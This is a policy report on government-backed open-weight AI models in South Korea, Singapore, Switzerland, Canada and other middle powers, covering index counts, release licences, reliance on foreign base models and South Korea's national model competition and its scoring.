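# State-backed open AI models in South Korea, India, Japan and other middle powers

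## What a national open-model program is

A national open-model program is a government-backed effort to build or adapt a general-purpose AI model under domestic control and publish it for anyone to download. South Korea, India, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland have government-backed models. Many governments that pay for a model publish it, but not all do.

Politicians usually call the aim "sovereign AI", a phrase without an agreed meaning. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a project if it has government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public funding for domestic computing power, models or data. By mid-2026 the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries, and about a third of them concerned models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*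 (2026).

These governments mostly want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers and to have AI that suits local conditions, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop. CNAS also cites defence needs, jobs and the wish for models that reflect local languages and norms.

### Weights, and how one model becomes another

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights, also known as parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the network's errors, and the final weights store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model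 and alter it.

The first stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing. The developer of a leading model runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training, which shapes the model for conversation or for a particular field, takes less computing and more human labour. Training from scratch means starting pre-training with random weights. A developer can instead take an existing model, called the base model, and continue training its weights. This avoids most of the cost, which for a leading system is now hundreds of millions of dollars.

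Singapore took the cheaper route of adapting an existing model. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had pre-trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects, and published the weights. AI Singapore, a national program launched by the country's National Research Foundation, chose the 32-billion-weight version, Qwen3-32B, as its base. The two partners then trained it on more than 100 billion additional tokens in Southeast Asian languages, about 1/360 of the number Alibaba had already used. Alibaba supplied technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluations. The resulting model, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, became available for free download in November 2025, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025).

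The next version relied on Alibaba even more. According to its model card, the documentation page published with a release, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* of May 2026 began as Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6-27B. AI Singapore then changed it only by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and by merging, which combines the weights of several models. The stronger model was also Alibaba's. Singapore's government paid for the work, and AI Singapore supplied the instruction data. Whether the result counts as a Singaporean model depends on the criterion. A copy on its own servers may be enough for a ministry worried about losing access, but Singapore could not have made the model without Alibaba.

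Singapore's national AI program has built its SEA-LION models on models from several suppliers. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the program had earlier used a model from Meta, the American company. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* catalogue page also lists versions built on Google's Gemma and on Apertus, Switzerland's own national model.

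By contrast, a consortium led by the telecom company SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days of pre-training. CNAS lists it at 519 billion parameters (weights) in total, of which 33 billion are active. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them to process each token. Active parameters are the ones used for a given token. Their number largely determines how much computing each token needs, while the total determines how much memory the model occupies.

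The total number of weights also limits who can run a downloaded model. At one byte per weight, A.X K1 takes up 519 gigabytes, so its weights alone would fill four of the 140-gigabyte chips on which SK Telecom trained it. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, compressed to half a byte per weight, needs about 16 gigabytes, and Alibaba Cloud says it runs on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

### Degrees of release

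The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that are published in full. Four of these levels, slightly regrouped, cover most national programs.

| Form of release | What a stranger can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API only | Send requests from their own software and receive answers; sometimes fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | The weights, a view of how people use the model, and the power to filter, repair or withdraw it |
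| Weights under a restricted licence | Download, run and alter the model, within the licence's conditions | A legal claim against anyone who breaks the conditions |
| Weights under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 | Download, run and alter the model, sell products made with it and pass on altered copies | Almost no say over later use |
| Weights, training data and code, free of use restrictions | All of that, and also examine what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, repeat the training | Almost no say over later use, and no secrets about how it made the model |

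An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A model accessed through an API stays on the developer's machines, so access lasts only as long as the developer and its government allow. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

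Once a model's weights are released, the licence is the only remaining restraint on their use, and it has to be enforced in court. Meta publishes its Llama models under restrictive conditions, but the models work just as well for people who ignore them. Companies with assets and reputations to protect will usually comply, but criminal groups have little reason to. For misuse, the choice between a restrictive and a permissive licence therefore matters much less than the choice between releasing weights and offering access only through an API. The licence has more effect on what legitimate firms and other national programs build. For example, A.X K1 is released under Apache 2.0, which lets any of them use it as a base model and sell the result.

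Publishing training data and code along with the weights mainly lets researchers check a developer's claims about a model, such as where it came from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers with only the weights can probe how a model behaves but cannot reproduce its training. Few developers publish all three, so "open-weight" describes most of these models better than the common label "open source".

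Once a developer has published weights, it cannot take them back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can issue a repaired version but cannot make people install it or see what they do with the old one. Safeguards offer limited protection because a user with the weights can train a model's refusals out of it, and Tse and colleagues note that a single altered copy can then spread to many others. Some releases leave even the initial safety training to the user. AI Singapore, for example, states on its model card that it has not aligned the May 2026 model for safety, and asks developers and users to do so themselves.

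How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, because people with few resources can study the model, adapt it to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Some analysts therefore judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By this measure, a national model weaker than those China's labs already publish would add almost no risk. But the same report warns that small additions can accumulate over successive releases, which is a reason to assess all the builders together as well as individually.

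### Which countries are middle powers

Analysts call most of these governments middle powers. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of the term, and writers on AI use it in at least two ways. One is based on economic rank. The analyst Anton Leicht applies the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, including Japan, South Korea and the larger European states.

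The rival definition depends on who builds the strongest models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count any jurisdiction that has influence through its market, region or rules but hosts no developer of frontier models (the most capable at a given date). They chose this test because economic rank would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They class a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither had passed the threshold by the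 end of July 2026.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines middle powers more loosely, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops.

The definitions cover many of the same countries today, but they would give different results if one of the national programs succeeded. If a Japanese company trained one of the most capable AI models, Japan would still be a middle power by economic rank, but not under the test that Schwab and colleagues use. That test would exclude Japan just when its choices began to matter most for any limit on AI. The most useful definition draws on both. A middle power is a country other than the United States or China that has real economic or diplomatic weight and hosts no developer of the most capable AI models.

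### The question

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in the bulletin *Urgent* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

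Neither announcement limits what anyone may build or release. Observers disagree about how far the talks could go. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes instead for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and third parties' use of AI. Brookings considers even Triolo's idea too ambitious for the next phase. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*, an analysis of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, lists the spread of open-weight models among the subjects the two sides put off or left out.

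If the American and Chinese governments agreed on real limits on AI, their agreement would cover only those two governments and the companies under them. Models built and released elsewhere would matter a great deal if limits fail unless many separate governments or developers keep to them (a many-player governance problem). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that limits would fail this way, since the risks of released weights cross borders and nobody can reverse the release. But a country that can only adapt what American and Chinese labs publish may have little power to undo their governments' agreement. How much other countries' models matter depends on how independent the builders are, how capable their models are, on what terms they release them, and whether their governments would accept limits.

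The more a national program depends on American or Chinese labs, the more a limit on those labs would affect it. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore would keep the Qwen models it has but would need another base for stronger ones. A country that trains from scratch would not face that problem, though it might still need American chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" because a government can control its models and data while renting or importing the layers beneath them. Program records show who paid, who won the contracts and whose hardware the winners used. The number of programs shows how widely governments have taken up model building, but a raw count treats a lightly adapted Qwen model the same as one trained from scratch. Researchers have methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights and behaviour, which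 can help to tell the two apart.

A country outside the deal could supply what the deal was meant to withhold only if its models were capable enough. A frontier-adjacent model, one that can do roughly what the strongest public models could do a year earlier, might suffice if the deal limited abilities those earlier models already had. Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, give the most direct comparison, and estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, give a rough check. Benchmark scores need careful interpretation. AI Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 ranked first in its size class on a Southeast Asian test whose datasets AI Singapore publishes. A high score in Burmese or Tamil is also weak evidence of skill at finding software flaws.

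Release terms are the easiest of the four to establish, since anyone can read a licence or try to download a file. The effects of a release are harder to judge. Safety tests can show whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and whether it still does after someone has tried to train it to stop refusing.

The evidence on governments' willingness to accept limits is more indirect. Legal surveys such as that of Schwab and colleagues record what duties a country already imposes on those who build models, and separate binding law from guidance. Official statements show what governments say they would agree to, but such statements are easy to make before anyone asks for a concession. Both sources call for caution because the Stanford FSI memo found that large-scale dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or rogue agents, had not been central to the debate over sovereignty. Theory can help explain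 what happens once several capable and independent builders exist, particularly whether each additional one makes an agreement harder to reach and keep, but it cannot establish that any such builder exists yet.

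## Counts of national programs, and the routes smaller countries take

Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon have released their CNAS index of sovereign AI projects twice. In April 2026 it listed 139 projects, including 50 language models, in 56 jurisdictions (Chavez 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). By August it listed 184 projects in 67 countries. Both totals exclude the United States and China. Most of the projects are data centres and similar infrastructure, and many of the models are adaptations of someone else's, so neither total is a count of new AI developers.

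### What CNAS counts as a project

CNAS's methodology memo, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), requires a government to have documented its support for a project in something like a law, a contract or a grant agreement. The government must also have contributed something material, such as money, tax credits or time on a public supercomputer, so a minister's endorsement is not enough. The project must explicitly aim to strengthen domestic AI for the sake of security, the economy, or language and culture. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS kept these minimums low so that a country would not be left out of the index just for being poor.

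Many governments publish no budgets for individual projects. CNAS then looks for a documented route by which public money reaches the project, and judges whether the project is substantial from its hardware, model size or reach. CNAS admits that this holds secretive governments to a different standard of evidence, but considers that better than leaving them out.

The rules exclude regulation without investment, most research grants, and commercial products marketed as "sovereign" without state backing. They also exclude ordinary purchases, such as a ministry buying its staff access to a commercial chatbot. A foreign supplier's project counts only if a public body is a partner or funder and the result is a local capability, such as a cluster of AI chips or a model trained for the national language.

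CNAS gives each project one of four statuses: announced, in procurement, in development or operational. It labels a model "trained from scratch" if the developer trained new base weights. Other labels describe how the developer changed an existing model, such as by compressing it, continuing its training on raw text or fine-tuning it on examples.

Each project has one entry, so Catalonia's language model is listed separately from Spain's, and a program that several countries share, such as the European Union's OpenEuroLLM, is listed once. India has 11 projects, the most of any country. CNAS reported in August that ten countries account for nearly 40% of all projects, while 40% of the countries have only one.

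| | April 2026 release | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Data run to | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| All projects | 139 | 184 |
| Countries or jurisdictions | 56 | 67, plus the European Union |
| Model projects | 50 | About 63 |
| Models trained from scratch | 17, plus 4 projects that also use an existing base | 21 in the index; "about 40 percent" of model projects in the accompanying commentary |
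| Projects that disclose a base model | 23 | 25 |
| Appearances of Meta's Llama as a base | 14 | 14 |

### How many of the projects are new models

In the August release, infrastructure makes up 59% of projects, models 32% and datasets 9%. Infrastructure's share is growing, as it accounted for 80% of the 41 projects governments launched in the first half of 2026. A national data centre could one day train a powerful model, but many will mostly run existing models.

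CNAS gives two figures for projects that train models from scratch. Its index lists 21 in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Its commentary on the same data puts them at about 40% of all model projects, which would be 25 out of 63. Neither publication explains the difference, but it may come from how CNAS counted mixed projects. In the April data, Chavez counted 17 projects that trained only from scratch and 4 that also built on an existing model. If CNAS left 4 mixed projects out of the 21 but included them in the 40%, both August figures would be correct. The 21 could also be April's 17 plus 4, carried over without an update. Governments outside the United States and China were probably backing between 21 and 25 from-scratch projects by mid-2026.

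Most of these models are small, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other seven or eight projects have 70 billion or more, and some come from the same country. South Korea's A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, is one of several models from a single national competition. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released a 180-billion-parameter version of its Falcon model in 2023, and a German consortium is building a 100-billion-parameter model called SOOFI, according to *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* (김, 2026), an overview in ZDNet's Korean edition.

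Parameter counts are a crude guide to capability. For example, A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model, uses fewer weights per token than a conventional 70-billion-parameter model. Even so, the count of larger from-scratch models, which is closer to 8 than to 184, is a better starting point than the headline total for estimating how many governments an agreement on advanced AI would need to include.

The other model projects mostly start from American weights. In the April data, 23 projects disclosed a base model, and Chavez counted 36 uses because some projects had several. Llama accounted for 14 of these, models from the French company Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for 3. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds. By August the American share of foreign bases was three-fifths. Llama still had 14 uses, so its use does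 not seem to have grown in the first half of 2026. Chinese models, which were almost absent before 2025, had reached Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan.

Most governments that back a model intend to let others download it. Of the 50 model projects in the April release, 26 had published weights under permissive licences and 11 had published them with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. Another 6 had promised an open release but not yet made one. Chavez adds these together to get 43 of 50, or 86%, though 37, or 74%, had released weights. Three projects were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA, an Omani model for internal government use and a Vietnamese administrative pilot. The release status of the other four was unclear.

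### How far to trust the totals

A count gives every project the same weight. The index has one entry for a University of Cape Town computing initiative with a grant of about $4.2 million, and one for an Abu Dhabi cloud computing project with a budget of $3.54 billion, more than 800 times as much. Japan's trillion-yen national AI company would likewise count the same as a small language model for a single province.

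Government investment is distributed very differently from the number of projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government investment, and the ten largest spenders for roughly 90%, according to CNAS. Outside that group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These sums are also uncertain, because CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent.

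The index also includes projects that have not yet produced a working model. It can list a project as "announced" once a government has documented its commitment, before the government has invited any bids. CNAS warns that such projects may be late or may never happen. It plans to record cancellations in its quarterly updates, but a stalled project can stay in the total until someone notices.

CNAS reports that the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 by mid-2026. But the index only includes projects that began, or received new investment for AI, on or after 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the count had to start near zero whatever governments were doing earlier. The later figures are better evidence of growth. Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, more in either half-year than in all of 2024.

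Dates for individual models can also mislead, because the index dates each project by its first announcement, and a base model adopted later can appear under that earlier date. Chavez places Qwen's first appearance in the index in late 2023, with the launch of Singapore's SEA-LION, but Singapore's program did not announce its move to Qwen until November 2025. The data are therefore a poor guide to when governments turned to Chinese models, though they still show which countries have used them.

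A country's apparent strength also depends on whether researchers count the companies headquartered there or the operations on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compared the two measures. Companies headquartered in Switzerland held nine positions in the chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounted for only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam held one position, while activity on Vietnamese territory accounted for four. They caution that neither kind of link alone means that the government is in control.

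The index is most useful for showing how widely governments have adopted these programs and which kinds they choose. South Korea, India and Japan run the largest programs in Asia. South Korea holds a competition, India subsidises many model builders, and Japan combines grants with a single national company. Other countries have taken different routes.

### Canada: buying shares in a company

Canada is investing in Cohere, a private Toronto company that already trains its own models and sells AI systems to businesses and governments. On 29 October 2026, the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion to buy shares in the company, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The August index closed before the announcement, so its figures don't include the investment.

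The government will pay in stages while Cohere reports on its progress. In return, Cohere has agreed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there, both by 2030. It will also keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada, fund research partnerships and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The stake is small. It is part of a funding round that Cohere says could reach C$7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $36 billion, so even the full investment would buy less than 5% of it. The government probably has more influence over Cohere through the staged payments than through its shareholder votes.

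Cohere had already received Canadian public money in September 2025, when the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada and another investor together committed $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

Cohere also has important foreign backers, including the American chipmaker Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group. In April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg, and Schwarz companies committed €500 million in financing to the venture, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026). These foreign ties help explain why Canada wanted a written commitment on the headquarters.

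Cohere adopted a more permissive licence before the government bought in. The licence for its 111-billion-parameter Command A forbids commercial use, according to Cohere Labs' model card, *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*. In May 2026 the company released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reported that this was the company's first release under that licence. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active, according to Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*. In its announcement, Cohere (2026) pitched the model to organisations that want to run AI on their own machines, and said it needs as few as two Nvidia H100 chips.

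None of the commitments in the government's announcement covers publishing model weights. Cohere could keep its next model private or publish a much stronger one without breaking any of them. If Canada joined an agreement to restrict the release of powerful models, it would probably need a law or a new contract to make Cohere comply, because a minority shareholder cannot normally dictate such a decision.

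Cohere's open releases have mostly been limited to model weights. The OSAI Index, which compares how open AI models are, found no information on data sources and no training code for the version of Command A that Cohere released in August 2025.

### Switzerland: publishing the data and methods

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with partner institutions and trained it on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, according to the centre (CSCS, 2026). The state contributes largely in kind, through researchers' time and the use of the machine. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported that the project uses a significant share of the country's public AI computing, and that not everyone agrees with the allocation.

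Swiss AI released the first version of Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026, both in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists 19 trillion pre-training tokens for the smaller model and 17 trillion for the larger. Both figures are higher than the roughly 10 trillion that SK Telecom's consortium used for A.X K1, and about half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Version 1.5 continues the training of version 1.0, so the base model is Swiss AI's own.

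The Apertus developers publish the weights, the training data and the recipes for using them, so outsiders can check what the model learned from. They also tried to leave out material whose owners had objected. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. The Apertus team published lists of the sites its filters excluded, and the September 2025 edition of the OSAI Index links to them. The developers designed for compliance from the start. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the first version's technical report, lists two people from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, among the advisers.

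Apertus 1.5 has an Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone downloading it from Hugging Face must also accept an acceptable use policy and share an email address. When people ask for their personal data to be removed, the team updates its filters and includes the change in later weights. It strongly advises users to download new weights every six months.

Openness reduces a model's performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open developer probably cannot use some data, which affects what the model can do. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The developers say they want a model that organisations can inspect and build on, not one that competes at the frontier. By that standard they have had some success. After a year, Apertus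 had four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and more than 100 derivative models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

### Singapore and Taiwan: adapting foreign weights

A program that adapts existing models can choose different bases for different purposes, as Singapore's has done with SEA-LION. AI Singapore built one version on Apertus rather than on Alibaba's Qwen, partly because Apertus is so open. Teo told Swissinfo that it matters for research to know exactly what data went into a model and how its developers trained it. Only a few published models meet that standard.

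Taiwan took a similar route with TAIDE, a government-backed model built on Llama, even though it has more of its own AI infrastructure than most countries. CNAS lists Taiwan, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the few places with working programs in computing, models and data.

Chavez found that projects built on existing weights generally release their own versions under the original developer's terms. A model built on Llama would come with Meta's conditions, even if a government paid for the extra training. The supply of new open models to build on may also be shrinking. Meta has said that its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Chavez sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed as well.

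Rich governments adapt foreign models too. In September 2025 the technology group G42 and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The United Arab Emirates is one of the two largest disclosed spenders in the index and had already trained its own model, Falcon. A government can evidently train its own models and also adapt foreign ones, so it is hard to put whole countries into categories.

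### Latin America: sharing one model

Countries can also pool their resources. Latam-GPT, which Chile leads, is meant to serve all of Latin America. A shared model spreads the cost and can draw on text from more than one country, which is valuable when commercial developers have paid little attention to a region's languages and history.

Latam-GPT is a pooled project, but its developers still relied on foreign weights by building it on Llama. Europe's OpenEuroLLM is a more ambitious pooled project whose participants train their models from scratch. Such projects could simplify an international agreement if partners settled on one set of release rules, but they could also make it harder to tell which government is responsible for a model. CNAS lists Latam-GPT under Chile, so the project does not add its other participants to the index's country count.

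### Kazakhstan: hiring an outside builder

Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct technical help from 01.AI, a Chinese start-up. The base was reportedly a proprietary Chinese model, according to CNAS. Both Kazakhstan and Singapore relied on Chinese companies, but Kazakhstan's dependence is deeper. Anyone with enough chips can download Qwen and repeat or change the adaptation, whereas a government that starts from a proprietary model needs the owner's cooperation.

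Morocco has made a similar choice with a French supplier. Chavez notes that it has partnered with Mistral to develop models in Arabic, Darija (Moroccan Arabic) and Amazigh. For an agreement on advanced AI, the builder's nationality may matter as much as the customer's. Limits that bound Chinese companies abroad as well as at home would cover 01.AI's work for Kazakhstan even if Kazakhstan signed nothing, but they would not cover Mistral's work for Morocco.

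## South Korea's national model competition

South Korea pays domestic companies to train large models from scratch and makes them compete for the support. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans shorten to "Dokpamo", in June 2025. The target was a Korean language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). By December 2026, three teams were still competing, and the government had decided to add a second, much more expensive program because it no longer believed the competition alone would bring Korean models close to the frontier.

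### How the competition works

Each applicant was a consortium led by one company. Fifteen applied, ten passed a document review, and the ministry chose five in August 2025, according to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kakao and KT, two big Korean technology companies, were not among the five.

| Lead company | Partners include | Stated aim in August 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
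|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, the chip designer FuriosaAI | A model that is both specialised and general-purpose | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | The game developer Krafton, 42dot, the chip designer Rebellions | AI agents for the public and for industry | In the third round |
| Upstage | The start-ups Nota, Lablup and Flitto | A model on par with the global leaders | In the third round |
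| Naver Cloud | Naver, the US start-up Twelve Labs, universities | One model for text, images and sound | Out since January 2026 |
| NC AI | Lotte Innovate, universities | A package of models with 200 billion parameters | Out since January 2026 |

The ministry planned rounds of about six months. At the end of each round, it would score every team's newest model, drop one team and give the remaining teams more computing power, until only two of the original five were left. Those two would get help scaling up their models throughout 2027.

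The five teams were to share 200 billion won (roughly $145 million) of support, according to The Korea Times (2025). The government lent most of the teams their computing power. Kan and colleagues estimate that in the first round it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train most AI models) and distributed them among LG, Upstage and NC AI. It rented them from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were competing in the program and had also won a separate tender to supply it with chips.

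The state also bought training data. The ministry set aside about 10 billion won for datasets for all the teams to share, including material from the National Archives and the patent office, and another 20 billion won for broadcast video. Kan and colleagues put first-round spending on data at about $45 million, most of which went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video. Each team could also get about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took it. Kan and colleagues estimate the government's budget for the whole competition at about $350 million, which is tiny by the standards of the large American labs.

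The competition split its chips among several teams. In *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, a report on the ministry's budget, 서 (2026) notes the complaint that the early rounds spread resources too thinly and that choosing the final models took too long for Korea to keep up with the frontier.

### What the teams agreed to release

When the ministry announced the five teams, it said all of them had proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially. Kan and colleagues describe a stricter rule requiring entrants to open-source all technical components. All four teams in the second round published their newest models in July 2026. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) compares the four designs using the technical documents the teams had posted on Hugging Face.

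The program promises open models, but licences that permit commercial use can still differ. SK Telecom released its first-round model, A.X K1, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A team could also allow commercial use but require users to credit it, or forbid particular applications. Anyone planning to build on one of these models therefore has to check the licence of that specific version.

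### The first cut, and a late entrant

In January 2026 the ministry scored the first five models out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user tests. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes the procedure. Of the benchmark points, 10 came from tests of mathematics, reasoning, reliability and safety run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, 20 from a set of 13 widely used tests, and 10 from tests matched to each team's own targets. For the expert review, ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs. For the user tests, 49 experienced AI users, including start-up founders, tried websites built on the models.

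LG ranked first in all three parts of the evaluation and received full marks from the users. Its total score was 90.2, compared with an average of 79.7. NC AI finished last and was eliminated, as the competition had planned for the lowest scorer.

The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, even though Naver had outscored NC AI. The rules required teams to train a model from newly initialised weights, but Naver had taken its vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. These encoders convert images and sound into a form a language model can process. Kan and colleagues point out that the government had been unclear about what entrants could reuse, and decided only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver accepted its disqualification and declined to reapply.

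That left three teams where the plan called for four, so the ministry held an extra contest for the empty place, which Motif Technologies won. Motif had spun out of Moreh, a Korean AI software company, in February 2025, and had $17 million in funding and fewer than 30 employees. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for its second-round model, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at September 2026 prices.

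### How Motif led the benchmark and lost the round

The second round kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed the benchmark tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a composite score from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the NIA's own tests accounted for the other 15. The version of the index in use combined nine tests covering professional tasks, banking tools, coding, scientific reasoning, long documents and how often a model makes up facts (서). The NIA tests added Korean language and context, safety and reliability, according to Asiae (2026).

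| Team | Model | Total parameters | AAII score | AAII points, out of 25 | Overall score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | 8.75 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 250 billion | 37 | 9.25 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | 7.75 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | 11.75 | 65.8 |

The ministry didn't publish overall scores. Han and Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news outlet Edaily, obtained Motif's detailed results and reported them in *Second Round of Dokpamo*. The other three totals in the table are unofficial, but they fit the official averages. The ministry's averages for the three parts add up to 68.9, and the four totals average 68.8.

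Motif 3 had by far the best AAII score, at 47. The ministry said that it ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). To get competition points, the ministry treated the index score as a mark out of 100 and divided it by four. Motif 3's 47 became 11.75 and LG's 31 became 7.75, which cut Motif 3's lead over LG from 16 points to 4. (Han and Kim's breakdown gives 11.9 for Motif 3, probably because the published index score is rounded.)

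No existing model could have earned all 25 points. Even the best American model, which scored 63 on the index in November, would have earned fewer than 16.

Motif then lost more on the other two parts than it had gained on the benchmarks. The ministry's averages make it possible to work out how the three surviving teams did on average:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three | Difference |
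|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 | −2.3 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 | −4.7 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.9 | −4.1 |

The user tests had the most effect on the result. They carried only 25 points, but the gap between the best and worst teams was 5 points, compared with 4 on the benchmarks, which carried the most points, and 2.4 in the expert review. When judges give every team similar marks, that part of the evaluation has little influence on the ranking, however many points it carries.

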